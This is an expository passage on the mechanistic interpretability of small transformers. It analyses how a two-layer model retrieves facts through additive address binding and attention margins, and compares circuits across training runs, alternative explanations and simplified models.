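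Each prompt listed the six pairs of neighbours in both directions, each followed by a label of +1 or −1 for whether the first item was greater. It ended with a query pair for the model to label. During training the query was always one of the listed pairs, so the prompt contained the answer. At test time the experimenters also asked about pairs such as B and D, whose order can be worked out only by combining two facts.

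The model had two attention-only layers with eight heads each. It learned the training queries perfectly, but on pairs of items that were not neighbours it performed at chance unless the pair included A or G. Pairs with A or G need no inference, because A is always the greater item and G always the smaller. Counting both orders of each pair, 18 of the 30 unseen pairs include A or G. A model that used this rule perfectly and guessed on the rest would average 80%, which could easily be mistaken for transitive inference. Geerts and colleagues avoided that mistake by reporting each pair separately.

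The mechanism was an induction circuit, in which second-layer heads attended to the label that followed the queried pair. When the experimenters removed the second-layer heads one at a time, only removing head 4 had much effect, even though it paid little attention to the right label. They then kept only head 4 and one other head, removing the remaining six. Accuracy now depended on how strongly the other head attended to the right label, so the heads that attended to it did contribute. Removing them one at a time had hidden this because the others could take over. Geerts and colleagues suggest that head 4 routes information that the model needs, though removing it doesn't show what that information is.

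When the training queries also included pairs that weren't neighbours, the same architecture learned to infer the order of such pairs in new prompts, though it took longer than for neighbours. Adding MLPs without changing the queries did not help.

The experimenters also trained a model on linear regression, where each prompt gives examples of inputs and outputs related by a new random matrix. They then tested it on transitive inference without further training. The model inferred the unseen relations and showed no induction circuit. Their explanation is that regression favours giving each item its own number, and comparisons between numbers are transitive.

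A model trained only on neighbours could also make the inference if the order stayed the same in every prompt, because it then learned the order in its weights. Redrawing the order for each prompt is the standard protection against memorisation, but it let the model get a perfect training score just by copying from the prompt.

The first model may still have been capable of transitive inference. As Geerts and colleagues point out, its training queries did not indicate that the relation was transitive, just as ReaSCAN's training commands never distinguished "and" from "that is". The transitive inference task in *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) trains a model on pairs up to a chosen distance apart in the order and tests it on pairs further apart. This is a fairer test if the chosen distance is at least two, because the training data then include relations that follow from others, and failure on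 longer chains is harder to attribute to an ambiguous rule.

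## What circuit does a small transformer learn for retrieving facts?

The fact-slot model has two layers with two attention heads each, and the team that trained it proposed a role for each head. The abstract of *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* is on the 2026 website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, and a team member describes the experiments in more detail in *Investigating Relational Composition*.

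In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt found evidence that language models link an entity to its attribute by adding a matching tag vector to each. The team wanted to know how a model builds such a vector, which the earlier work had left unexplained. They trained the model, with its 256-dimensional residual stream, until it made no errors, and then reverse-engineered it.

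### Following one prompt through the model

Take the Anna prompt again:

`Anna lives_in Paris , Ben lives_in Oslo , Anna works_in Rome , Clara lives_in Rome , Ben works_in Paris , lives_in Anna ?`

Before Layer 0, the vectors at the five commas encode only a comma and perhaps its position. Layer 0 adds a fact to each vector. At the first comma, L0H0 adds a vector that encodes Anna and "lives_in" (the fact's address), and L0H1 adds a vector that encodes Paris (the payload). The two heads do the same at the other four commas.

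| Fact slot | Address from L0H0 | Payload from L0H1 | What matches the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna + lives_in | Paris | entity and relation |
| 2 | Ben + lives_in | Oslo | relation |
| 3 | Anna + works_in | Rome | entity |
| 4 | Clara + lives_in | Rome | relation |
| 5 | Ben + works_in | Paris | nothing |

L0H0 also operates at the question mark, where it collects "lives_in" and "Anna" from the query. Each Layer 1 head turns this information into a query vector, compares it with the keys at the five commas, and attends to the first comma. It then copies the payload from that comma, which raises the logit of Paris.

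In an induction circuit, the first layer only has to prepare the keys, because the current token already supplies the query. Here the current token is a question mark, which is useless as a query, so Layer 0 has to prepare both the query and the keys. The same head, L0H0, does this at the commas and at the question mark. It applies the same matrices to "Anna" in both places, so the name is encoded in the same form, and Layer 1 can match by similarity instead of converting between two encodings.

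L0H0's task is harder than the table suggests. At a comma, it must skip the preceding token, which is the value, and collect the two before that, but at the question mark it must collect the two tokens just before. This is possible because a comma and a question mark produce different queries, which can favour different distances. Entities and values probably come from the same pool of symbols, in which case the head can't distinguish them by identity and must rely on position. The team reports what the heads' outputs contain but not where the heads attend, so we don't know exactly how L0H0 selects the right tokens. L0H1's task is easier because the value always comes directly before the comma, so a previous-token head like the one in the induction circuit would be enough.

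### What the probes locate

The evidence for Layer 0 begins with linear probes. The team trained them to read the task's variables at several points in the model.

| Variable | Position | Activation | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | comma | residual stream before Layer 0 | 1.13% |
| Value | comma | L0H0 output | 0.0% |
| Value | comma | L0H1 output | 100% |
| Value | comma | residual stream after Layer 0 | 100% |
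| Entity-relation pair | comma | L0H0 output | 100% |
| Entity-relation pair | comma | residual stream after Layer 0 | 100% |
| Queried entity | question mark | L0H0 output | 100% |
| Queried relation | question mark | L0H0 output | 100% |

The score before Layer 0 is 1.13%, about what guessing among 100 possible values would give, because nothing has yet moved the value to the comma. Head L0H1 moves it there in Layer 0.

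The 0.0% probe accuracy for L0H0 is odd, and the write-up doesn't explain it. If the head's output contained no information about the value, the probe should still have been right about 1% of the time by chance. That would be about 80 correct guesses on the 8,000 test prompts, even with only one fact from each. A reliably wrong probe can be a sign that the output contains information about what the value isn't, but this result gives no reason to think that the model could read the value from L0H0.

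The probes also only partly test whether the two heads carry different information. They show that L0H0's output doesn't reveal the value, but the team doesn't report trying to read the entity or the relation from L0H1. That head could also carry some of the address. If it does, the patching experiment described below suggests that this information doesn't determine the answer.

Layer 1 receives the Layer 0 heads' outputs only as a sum, added to the original comma vector. The two results for the residual stream after Layer 0 show that a linear classifier can still recover both the address and the payload perfectly from this sum.

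A linear probe's perfect score on the entity-relation pair doesn't show how the model represents the pair. The probe could score 100% whether the model has an unrelated vector for each of the 1,000 pairs, like a lookup table, or combines one vector for the entity with one for the relation.

### An address made by addition

To distinguish these possibilities, the team recorded L0H0's output at every comma in the 8,000 test prompts. That comes to about 52,000 commas if the four prompt lengths are equally common, or some 52 for each pair. They averaged the vectors for each pair and compared the 1,000 averages with the formula

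$$\text{address}(e, r) \approx \mu + u_e + v_r,$$

where $\mu$ is a mean shared by all pairs, $u_e$ is a vector for the entity and $v_r$ is a vector for the relation. If the formula holds exactly, then

$$\text{address}(\text{Anna}, \text{lives\_in}) - \text{address}(\text{Ben}, \text{lives\_in}) = u_{\text{Anna}} - u_{\text{Ben}},$$

and the difference is the same for "works_in" or any other relation. A lookup table would have no such regularity.

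The formula explained 99.8% of the variance between the averages. The mean cosine similarity between an actual average and its prediction was 0.9996, and the lowest was 0.9921, an angle of about seven degrees. The cosines make the fit look slightly better than it is, because the actual and predicted vectors both contain $\mu$. The explained variance avoids this problem because it counts only differences from the mean.

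The formula explains 99.8% of the variance, far more than its flexibility alone could account for. There are probably 100 entities and 10 relations, which make 1,000 pairs. Apart from the mean, the formula would then have 99 independent entity vectors and 9 independent relation vectors to fit 999 independent differences. If the model used a lookup table with an unrelated random vector for each pair, the formula would explain only about 108/999, or 11%, of the variance.

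It is less surprising once we look at what an attention head can compute. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) writes a head's output as a weighted sum of transformed input vectors. If L0H0 attends almost entirely to the entity and the relation, its output at a comma is

$$z \approx \alpha_e W_V x_e + \alpha_r W_V x_r,$$

where $x_e$ and $x_r$ are the two tokens' vectors and $\alpha_e$ and $\alpha_r$ are the attention weights. When the weights are the same for every fact, this is exactly the additive formula. The lookup table was never really available to this model. In Layer 0 each token's vector contains only that token and its position, and a head can mix such vectors but can't replace a mixture with an arbitrary new vector.

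The additive formula could still have failed if the attention weights varied across pairs. The weights sum to one, so when a name gets more attention, the relation gets less, and its contribution depends on the name. The close fit therefore shows that L0H0 divides its attention in roughly the same way for every pair. It doesn't show that training favors a sum over a lookup table. Testing that would require a model that could learn either, such as one with an MLP after the first attention layer.

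The fit also describes averages, which remove anything that varies among facts with the same pair, such as their place in the prompt. But the probes cover individual facts, and their perfect scores imply that this variation is too small to confuse one pair with another.

The whole fact slot comes close to the additive matrix binding, $Ax + By$, that Wattenberg and Viégas describe. Leaving out the comma's own vector, the slot contains

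$$A(\alpha_e x_e + \alpha_r x_r) + B x_v,$$

where $x_v$ is the value's vector, $A$ is the product $W_O W_V$ for L0H0, and $B$ is the same product for L0H1. The entity and the relation share a matrix, which does no harm because "lives_in" is never an entity. The entity and the value do need different matrices if they come from one pool. In a fact such as "Anna knows Ben", the model has to keep track of which person is the entity, and it can do so because a different head writes each of them. The model in *Order by Scale* instead marked order by strength.

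### Why a sum is enough to find the fact

The query is for a fact that matches both Anna and "lives_in", but a sum has no component that represents the combination. The sum is still sufficient because Layer 1 only has to rank the facts.

A key is a linear function of the residual stream, and the score is a dot product of the query with the key. So if the address is a sum, the score of fact $i$ is also a sum:

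$$s_i = c + f(e_i) + g(r_i).$$

Here $f(e_i)$ is the score that the entity's vector contributes for the current query, $g(r_i)$ is the relation's contribution, and $c$ is the same for every fact. The payload would contribute a third term, but the key matrix can ignore it if the payload lies in directions that the address doesn't use. There is enough room for this. The address needs about 110 directions with 100 entities and 10 relations, the payload needs 100, and the residual stream has 256. (If the model rescales its vectors before each layer, as many transformers do, the scores are only approximately additive.)

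Now suppose that the queried entity contributes at least $m$ points more than any other entity, and the queried relation at least $m$ points more than any other relation. Write $e^*$ and $r^*$ for the queried entity and relation and $s^*$ for the target's score. The target's lead over a distractor is

$$s^* - s_i = [f(e^*) - f(e_i)] + [g(r^*) - g(r_i)].$$

A distractor can share the entity or the relation but not both, provided that no pair occurs twice in a prompt. At least one bracket is therefore $m$ or more, and the other is never negative, so the target leads every distractor by at least $m$. With $n$ facts, and counting only the commas, the softmax gives the target a weight of

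$$w = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_i e^{s_i}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i e^{-(s^* - s_i)}} \geq \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-m}},$$

where the sums run over the $n-1$ distractors and the $e$ raised to a power is the usual constant. For eight facts and a lead of ten points, $e^{-10}$ is about 0.0000454. Seven times that is 0.000318, so the target gets at least 99.97% of the attention.

If a matching entity and a matching relation each add 10 to a slot's attention score, the five fact slots in the Anna prompt score 20, 10, 10, 10 and 0. Three of the four distractors match only the entity or only the relation, and together they get less than 0.014% of the attention. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the model doesn't need a separate detector for slots that match both.

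With eight facts, a Layer 1 head at the question mark can read 35 positions, 27 of which are not commas. If these also scored ten points below the target, the target's attention weight would be 99.85%, only slightly lower than when counting the commas alone.

Solving the bound for $m$ gives the lead that guarantees a given weight:

$$m = \ln\left(\frac{(n-1)\,w}{1-w}\right).$$

Getting 99% of the attention requires a lead of 6.5 points with eight facts and 11.5 points with 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of facts raises the required lead by only about 2.3 points.

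The scheme depends on keeping one fact in each slot. If one comma gathered both "Anna works_in Rome" and "Ben lives_in Oslo", its address would contain Anna and "lives_in" from different facts. It would score 20 points, as many as the true match. Wattenberg and Viégas warn about this ambiguity.

### The measured margins

The team then computed the dot products between the queries at the question mark and the keys at the commas. In both Layer 1 heads, the correct comma had the highest score in 100% of the test prompts. Its mean margin over the strongest wrong comma was 103.2 points in L1H0 and 102.5 in L1H1.

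These margins look like the $m$ of the derivation, but only if they come from the scores that the softmax receives. A transformer normally divides each dot product by the square root of the head's size before the softmax, and it is unclear from the write-up whether the margins include this step. The write-up's names for the recording points match those of TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability. The library does this division by default, according to TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformerConfig*, and TransformerLens' *transformer lens.components.attention* defines its attention scores as the values immediately before the softmax. Margins taken from those scores would include the division, but margins that the team computed directly from queries and keys might not.

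The target receives nearly all the attention whether or not the margins are already scaled. If they are unscaled, they must be divided by the square root of the head size. If the two heads split the width of 256 evenly, each has a size of 128, and the square root is about 11.3. Margins of 103.2 and 102.5 then shrink to about 9.1, which gives the target at least 99.92% of the attention among eight commas. If the margins are already scaled, the distractors' share is around $10^{-44}$.

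There are two inconclusive reasons to suspect that the scores are unscaled. First, the team also compared queries from one head with keys from the other, which the model never does, so they must have multiplied at least those vectors themselves. Second, training does little to push a margin as high as 103, because widening it beyond about ten points adds almost no attention.

As a control, the team paired L1H0's queries with L1H1's keys, and the reverse. The correct comma then ranked first about as often as expected by chance, which is around 16% if the four prompt lengths are equally common, and the mean margins were negative. So the match depends on the query and key matrices that one head learned together, rather than on a general resemblance between the question mark and the right comma that any query and key would pick up.

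The smallest margin would be more informative than the mean, because the mean can be large even if the margin is small in some prompts. Ranking first in every prompt guarantees only that the correct comma's margin is always above zero. A correct comma that scores 0.1 points above each of seven others gets about 14% of the attention.

Sorting the margins by type of distractor would also test whether Layer 1 uses the address additively and measure how much the relation contributes. According to the derivation, the target's lead over a fact with the same relation comes only from the entity, and its lead over a fact with the same entity comes only from the relation. Its lead over a fact that shares neither should be the sum of those two leads. If the team sampled pairs at random, few prompts would contain a second fact about the queried entity, so the overall mean would be a poor measure of the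 relation's contribution.

### Moving an address from one fact to another

Probes and dot products show what information the model has and which comma its heads attend to most. The team patched L0H0's output at the commas to test whether the address controls the answer.

In the Anna prompt, the experimenter replaces the address at the second comma, "Ben + lives_in", with the target's address, "Anna + lives_in", and leaves the payload, Oslo, alone. Two commas now have the queried address, one with the payload Paris and the other with Oslo. If Layer 1 selects by address, each comma should get about half the attention. The head would then copy an equal mixture of the two payloads, which favours neither city. In the team's experiment, this first change did leave the model uncertain between the original target and the distractor.

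They then corrupted the original address as well, so that only the distractor's slot matched the query. The model now output the distractor's value. The mean difference between the logits, the distractor's minus the original answer's, went from −24.46 to +24.49. A difference of 24.46 makes one answer about 40 billion times as probable as the other, so the model went from near certainty in the original answer to near certainty in the distractor's.

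The two figures are almost equal in size, which also fits the proposed mechanism. If Layer 1 copies payloads in proportion to attention, the logit difference should be roughly

$$24.5 \times (w_{\text{distractor}} - w_{\text{target}}),$$

where the weights are the attention on the two commas. With nearly all the attention on the target it is about −24.5, with an even split it is zero, and with nearly all the attention on the distractor it is +24.5. Apart from their addresses, the slots seem to be interchangeable.

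This experiment is stronger evidence than the probes because it changes the answer in a direction the team could predict. Adding a matching address elsewhere shows that the address determines which slot the model reads, whereas corrupting the target's address alone would have shown only that the model needs it.

The experiment also provides indirect evidence about the payload, which the team didn't patch. The patched model answers with the distractor's own value, Oslo in our example, although the patch didn't insert Oslo anywhere. If Layer 1 now reads the second comma, that comma's vector must already have contained Oslo. The vector didn't contain Oslo before Layer 0, and the patch replaced everything L0H0 had added, so only L0H1 can have supplied it. A direct test would replace L0H1's output at the selected comma with the output for "Lima" and check whether the model answers Lima.

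But the patch moves whole addresses, so it doesn't test whether the model uses them as sums. One test would be to add $u_{\text{Anna}} - u_{\text{Ben}}$ to the address at the second comma. If the additive account is right, this should turn "Ben + lives_in" into "Anna + lives_in" and have the same effect as moving the whole address. A similar change to the relation should turn the third fact into a match. A simpler test would be to replace every address with its additive prediction and check whether accuracy stays at 100%. The write-up reports none of these tests, so the 0.2% of the variance that the additive account doesn't explain could affect the model's answers, though the large margins make that unlikely.

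The write-up of the patching experiment also leaves out what the team put in place of the original address and the share of prompts in which the answer changed. There is no control in which they moved an address that doesn't match the query, which should have had no effect.

### From the payload to the answer

The last step has the least direct evidence. The team concludes that Layer 1 passes the selected payload on to the output. A model this small has hardly any other route, because only the matrix that produces the logits follows Layer 1, and the question mark's own vector can't contain the answer unless a head has brought it there. But the team doesn't trace how the Layer 1 heads turn a payload into a higher logit for the right value. One way to test this would be to multiply the payload vector for each of the 100 values by a head's $W_V$ and $W_O$ and then by the final matrix, and check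 whether the right value gets the highest logit.

This would also show what each Layer 1 head contributes. L1H0 and L1H1 select the same comma equally reliably and with almost the same margin. One of them may be redundant, each may supply part of the logit difference, or each may be better at copying some of the values. Removing one head at a time or training a model with a single Layer 1 head would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports neither experiment.

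On prompts with more than eight facts, which the team doesn't report either, unfamiliar token positions are more likely to break the model first than competition between facts, because L0H0 probably relies on position to distinguish entities from values. If the scaled margin is about 9.1 and stays there, the correct comma would still get over 99.4% of the attention when competing with 49 others.

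All these measurements come from one trained model, the only run reported. Training starts from random weights, so in another run L0H0 could easily carry the payload and L0H1 the address, which would change only the labels. Another run could also produce two heads that each carry some of both.

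## Is that circuit the only one, and the only explanation?

Retraining the fact-slot model might produce a different circuit. Even for the one model the team analysed, a different explanation might fit the measurements equally well. Most of the evidence on both points comes from other small tasks.

### Three networks, three circuits

In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained three transformers of the same design on chains of facts. For example, if an input contains the pairs CD, BC and AB, the query A leads to B, then to C and finally to D. The one-step version is the induction task. Each input mixes four chains and represents its symbols by new random vectors, so a network can't memorise which symbol follows which.

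Each network had 12 layers with one attention head per layer. All three solved the task with a mean squared error below 0.01, compared with about 1 for always answering zero. Muşat worked out their circuits from the attention maps and found that each network used only four of its heads. The first of the four always linked the two symbols of a pair, as the previous-token head does in an induction circuit. The rest of the circuit differed greatly between networks. Each circuit was larger than necessary, since three heads are enough for three steps.

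To check these circuits, Muşat replaced the attention of each useful head with an ideal version that put all its weight on the expected position, and gave the remaining heads a fixed, uninformative pattern. The error stayed below 0.05. With these replacements in place, removing any one of the useful connections raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89, except for the first useful head, where it reached only 0.05 to 0.1. Removing that head's connection had less effect because the head normally determines where later heads attend, and Muşat had already set their attention by hand.

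The three networks had many ways to differ. Muşat proves, for a simplified model of attention, that a chain of $D$ steps needs at least $\log_3(2D)$ layers, because each layer can at most triple the stretch of the chain that one position has information about. For three steps the bound is two layers, but these networks had 12, and there are 495 ways to choose four layers out of 12. A two-layer model that needs both layers can't vary in which layers it uses, so a retrained fact-slot model would probably vary less.

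The training targets also mattered. Muşat trained 64 networks of one to eight layers to output every symbol along the chain, and another 64 to output only the last. All 64 in the second group failed, with errors above 0.7, even though their chains were shorter, with three steps instead of five. Muşat calls the intermediate targets an implicit curriculum, because the early symbols are easier and prepare the network for the later ones. In every run of the first group, the error fell for the first symbol, then for the second, and so on.

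In a 24-layer network trained on four-step chains, for example, heads in Layers 13 and 20 first formed an induction circuit. A head in Layer 21 then reused that circuit to take the second step, and heads in Layers 22 and 23 later added the last two steps. The order of learning was therefore much more regular than the resulting circuits.

### Six runs of a key-value task

*Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, a study self-published in 2026, is closer to relational retrieval. A prompt in *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers* looks like this:

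`Mara amber ; Ivo cedar ; Sera linen ; Q Ivo ->`

The answer is cedar. A fact has a key and a value but no relation, so the model has to match only the key. The models have two layers with two heads each, like the fact-slot model, but they also have MLPs.

The study trained six models. Three began with two facts per prompt and moved on to three, and the other three saw three facts throughout. All six ended with a perfect score on the test prompts, and they also did well on prompts with four facts, which none had seen in training. A model from an earlier experiment in the same study, trained on only 5,000 prompts with eight keys and eight values, did much worse, with accuracy falling from 95.6% on three facts to 72.8% on four.

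The table lists the six runs, with layers counted from zero. "Selecting" means attending to the right fact. The last column gives the epoch (pass through the training data) when the selection score first passed the study's threshold.

| Run | Accuracy, four facts | Head whose removal costs most accuracy | Best selecting head | Best copying head | 90% accuracy at epoch | Clean selection at epoch |
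|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum, seed 0 | 100% | L0H0 (81 points) | L1H1 | L1H1 | 28 | 114 |
| Curriculum, seed 1 | 99.7% | L0H0 (45 points) | L1H1 | L1H1 | 15 | 31 |
| Curriculum, seed 2 | 98.0% | L1H0 (79 points) | L1H0 | L1H0 | 37 | never |
| No curriculum, seed 0 | 99.9% | L0H0 (70 points) | L1H0 | L1H1 | 12 | 122 |
| No curriculum, seed 1 | 99.9% | L0H0 (73 points) | L1H0 | L1H0 | 17 | 17 |
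| No curriculum, seed 2 | 100% | L0H1 (68 points) | L1H0 | L1H0 | 20 | 131 |

The study's main conclusion is that the roles heads play are more stable across runs than which heads play them. In every run, a Layer 1 head selects the fact and a Layer 1 head copies the value. The most important head is usually in Layer 0, but it is not always the same head.

The stability in Layer 1 is less surprising than it sounds, because a two-layer model has no other layer where it can look up a value by its key.

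It also means little that two runs relied on L1H1 for selection and four on L1H0, because swapping all the weights of the two heads would change only their names. Two other differences are more substantial. In one run, removing a Layer 1 head did more damage than removing either Layer 0 head, and in another, the best selecting head and the best copying head were different.

The best head in a run may be only slightly better than the other Layer 1 head. The study compared the selection scores of all four heads between runs and found a cosine similarity above 0.97 for every pair of runs with the same curriculum setting. Some of these pairs had different best heads, which is hard to explain unless the other Layer 1 head was a close second. Both Layer 1 heads of the fact-slot model also pick the right comma. If Layer 1 heads can partly replace each other but both depend on one Layer 0 head, that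 would explain why removing the Layer 0 head usually hurts performance more.

The matching step was the hardest to locate. Probes could read the queried key and the selected value almost perfectly, but could not reliably identify the matching fact in any of the six runs. Interventions on this variable passed the study's threshold in four runs, so the model seems to use it. The study concludes that matching is spread across the model.

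A simpler reason may be that query-key matching takes a dot product between two positions, so the model never needs to represent "the second fact" anywhere. The head copies the fact's value to the question mark or arrow, but not the fact's number. A probe for that number could then fail even if one head did all the matching. Examining the attention scores, as the fact-slot study did when it measured the margins, would be a better test.

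The curriculum wasn't necessary. Without it, the models reached the same accuracy and did slightly better on four facts. This doesn't contradict Muşat, whose curriculum uses intermediate targets to reward the network for the first step of a chain. Starting with two facts instead reduces the number of distractors, and a key-value prompt has only one step, so it has no intermediate answer to reward. Interventions on the matching variable passed the threshold in all three runs with the curriculum and in one of three without it, but three runs are too few to say whether that difference is real.

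The point in training at which a researcher examines a run can matter as much as the choice of run. The run with curriculum and seed 0 was 90% accurate at epoch 28, but its selection score passed the threshold only at epoch 114. The run marked "never" ended with a selection score of 0.919 but didn't meet the study's other requirement of at least 0.75 on every type of prompt. These epochs depend on the thresholds, though nearby thresholds gave a similar spread.

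The study used a small transformer, trained to predict the next word of a single story, as a negative control. The model memorised the text, scoring 100% on the training examples and 2.6% on the test examples, and the measurements showed no convincing selection or copying. So the measurements don't indicate a retrieval circuit in every trained transformer. A model trained on key-value prompts with shuffled answers would be a closer control, since it would differ from the six models only in having nothing to retrieve.

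### The same learning curve, but the same circuit?

Six runs on chains of variable assignments looked more alike. Wu and colleagues found that their model first learned to take the answer from the first lines of a program and only later learned to follow the chain. When they repeated the training with five more seeds, each run went through the same three phases: the model learned to answer with some number, then its accuracy levelled off at a middling value, and finally its accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

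The similar plateaus suggest that the model learned a similar shortcut in every run. But the comparison covers only accuracy, and the key-value models reached the same accuracy while dividing the computation differently. The evidence for how the model follows chains still comes from the original seed.

In that run, the shortcut for line 2 faded during training, while the one for line 1 remained. The model had trained on programs of only one length, and Wu and colleagues then tested it on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17.

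The shortcut thus caused errors on programs that the general mechanism could probably have solved. That mechanism handled chains of up to 13 steps, after training on at most four, as long as the answer wasn't in the first two lines. An account that mentions only chain-following and one that adds the shortcut predict the same answers on the training distribution, but different answers on shorter and longer programs.

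Circuits also vary with the task and architecture. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied another symbolic task with several reasoning steps. Their model works on steps in parallel and stores intermediate results at selected token positions, up to a limit set by its depth. The storage resembles a fact slot, but it holds the result of a step.

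A model's size can affect how cleanly it separates the steps of a task. *A Implies B* (2024) trained three-layer transformers on small logic problems. These models solved the problems almost perfectly, but they used the same parts of the network to process the facts and write the proof. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B were less accurate and used separate groups of attention heads for these steps. A larger Gemma model had the same groups, plus some heads for logical operators that the smaller one seemed to lack.

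### Marking order by strength

Two models can also differ in how they write a pair into a vector, even if they move the same information to the same place. The transformer in *Order by Scale*, which marks order by relative strength, is an example. Take two items with the vectors $x = (1, 0)$ and $y = (0, 1)$. With a weight of two for the first item, the two orders become

$$2x + y = (2, 1), \qquad x + 2y = (1, 2).$$

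Additive matrix binding would give each role its own directions instead. For example, the first item could go into the first two of four coordinates and the second item into the last two:

$$(x, y) \to (1, 0, 0, 1), \qquad (y, x) \to (0, 1, 1, 0).$$

In this second code, a reader can tell that $x$ came first because the first coordinate is active. In the scale code, the direction of $x$ is active in both orders, and its strength alone doesn't show the order either. Halving $(2, 1)$ gives $(1, 0.5)$, where $x$ has the same strength as in $(1, 2)$, so a reader has to compare the strengths of $x$ and $y$. The scale code is a special case of $Ax + By$, with $A$ twice the identity matrix and $B$ the identity, but these matrices don't give either role its own direction.

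A single attention head can easily produce a code of this kind. It applies the same matrices to both items, so it can treat them differently only through its attention weights, for example by putting two thirds on one and one third on the other. If the weights were equal, adding position vectors $p_1$ and $p_2$ to the items first wouldn't distinguish the two orders, because both would give $x + y + p_1 + p_2$.

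The address in the fact-slot model is also a weighted sum that passes through one head, but it doesn't have to mark order, because a name is never a relation. Suppose instead that each fact linked an ordered pair of people to a city, and that the prompt contained both "Anna Ben Paris" and "Ben Anna Oslo". An address with equal weights would be the same for both facts, so the model would have to use unequal weights or a second head. The two mechanisms may therefore differ because the tasks have different requirements, rather than because the models differ in what they can learn. A task with ordered pairs of people would be a good test of this.

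### Thousands of explanations for one network

The differences so far have been between models, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards of evidence allow only one explanation of a single network. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets those standards.

They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough that they could test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR without error. For each of these 85 circuits, they then looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates whose values agreed with the activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an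 average of about 536 per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from an algorithm to the network. XOR of $A$ and $B$ can be computed as "($A$ or $B$) but not both", or as "$A$ without $B$, or $B$ without $A$". They took two such algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a match, they patched in an intermediate result from another input, both in the algorithm and in the neurons, and compared the outputs. The outputs always agreed for 159 assignments of neurons, including some for each algorithm, so by this test the network implements both.

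The total depends partly on how circuits are counted. A working circuit often still works with an unneeded connection added, so many of the 85 probably contain others in the set. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Needing one more neuron would also be an odd reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. This fits Muşat's results, where runs differed most when the networks had many more layers than they needed.

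XOR has only four possible inputs (plus noise in this experiment), so it gives unusually little evidence for choosing between explanations. A retrieval task has vastly more possible prompts, and every variable takes many values, but this alone may not be enough to single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

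A researcher with a fully controlled task can at least list the alternative circuits. If either Layer 1 head of the fact-slot model could copy the value without the other, at least three of the 16 subsets of heads would score 100%: all four heads, and the two sets of three that leave out one Layer 1 head. These circuits differ in which head copies the value, but in all of them the model finds the value by matching an address.

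A disagreement about the algorithm is more serious, but researchers can look for a prompt or an intervention on which the competing accounts predict different answers. For example, changing only the entity part of an address should distinguish the additive account from a lookup table. No such test can separate two accounts that agree on every possible prompt and intervention. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system differently but make the same predictions. They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is meant to predict or control the model.

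### Explanations that hold only on familiar prompts

Two accounts that make the same predictions on the usual prompts may still make different ones on new prompts. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with sequences of balanced brackets, such as "[ { } ]". A two-layer transformer had to predict the right closing bracket. Its second layer uses nesting depth to find the last unmatched opening bracket.

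The experimenters then used a common method for understanding a head, reducing its queries and keys to the few directions in which they varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With four directions, the simplified model almost always gave the same answer as the original on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original model generalises.

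Friedman and colleagues found the opposite effect with a different simplification, which gave all of the head's attention to the position with the highest score. The simplified model performed about the same as the original, except when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. The original sometimes ranked the right bracket first but spread too much attention over others.

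They found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. One head, which behaved like an induction head, stood out when the next character belonged to a name that had occurred earlier. After they reduced its queries and keys to 16 dimensions, the model made the same prediction as before in 75% of these cases in Java, and in as few as 61% in programming languages it wasn't trained on. The simplification had therefore removed something the head used for copying, and the loss mattered more in unfamiliar code.

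The fact-slot account makes both kinds of simplification. It treats the address as a sum, which leaves out 0.2% of the variance between pairs, and it treats Layer 1 as reading only the matching comma, which leaves out any attention to the other commas. Neither omission seems to matter on prompts with five to eight facts. With 50 facts, the real model might spread its attention too thinly to answer correctly, while the simplified one would still succeed. The omitted 0.2% could also matter for pairs the model had never seen.

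Researchers can address this problem by testing the simplified model where the original might fail, for example on prompts with 50 facts, with six facts about Anna, or with held-out pairs. The simplified model should succeed and fail on the same prompts as the original. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time, and note that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

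Testing more prompts can't cover every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a model works to prove a lower limit on its accuracy over all inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

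The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of one in a number raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 50, 7 and 49, then 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets nearly all the rest, so the model should output 50. Gross and colleagues worked out this mechanism in one model and then confirmed that the measurements were similar in all 151. A single-head model can arrange the computation in far fewer ways than Muşat's 12-layer model.

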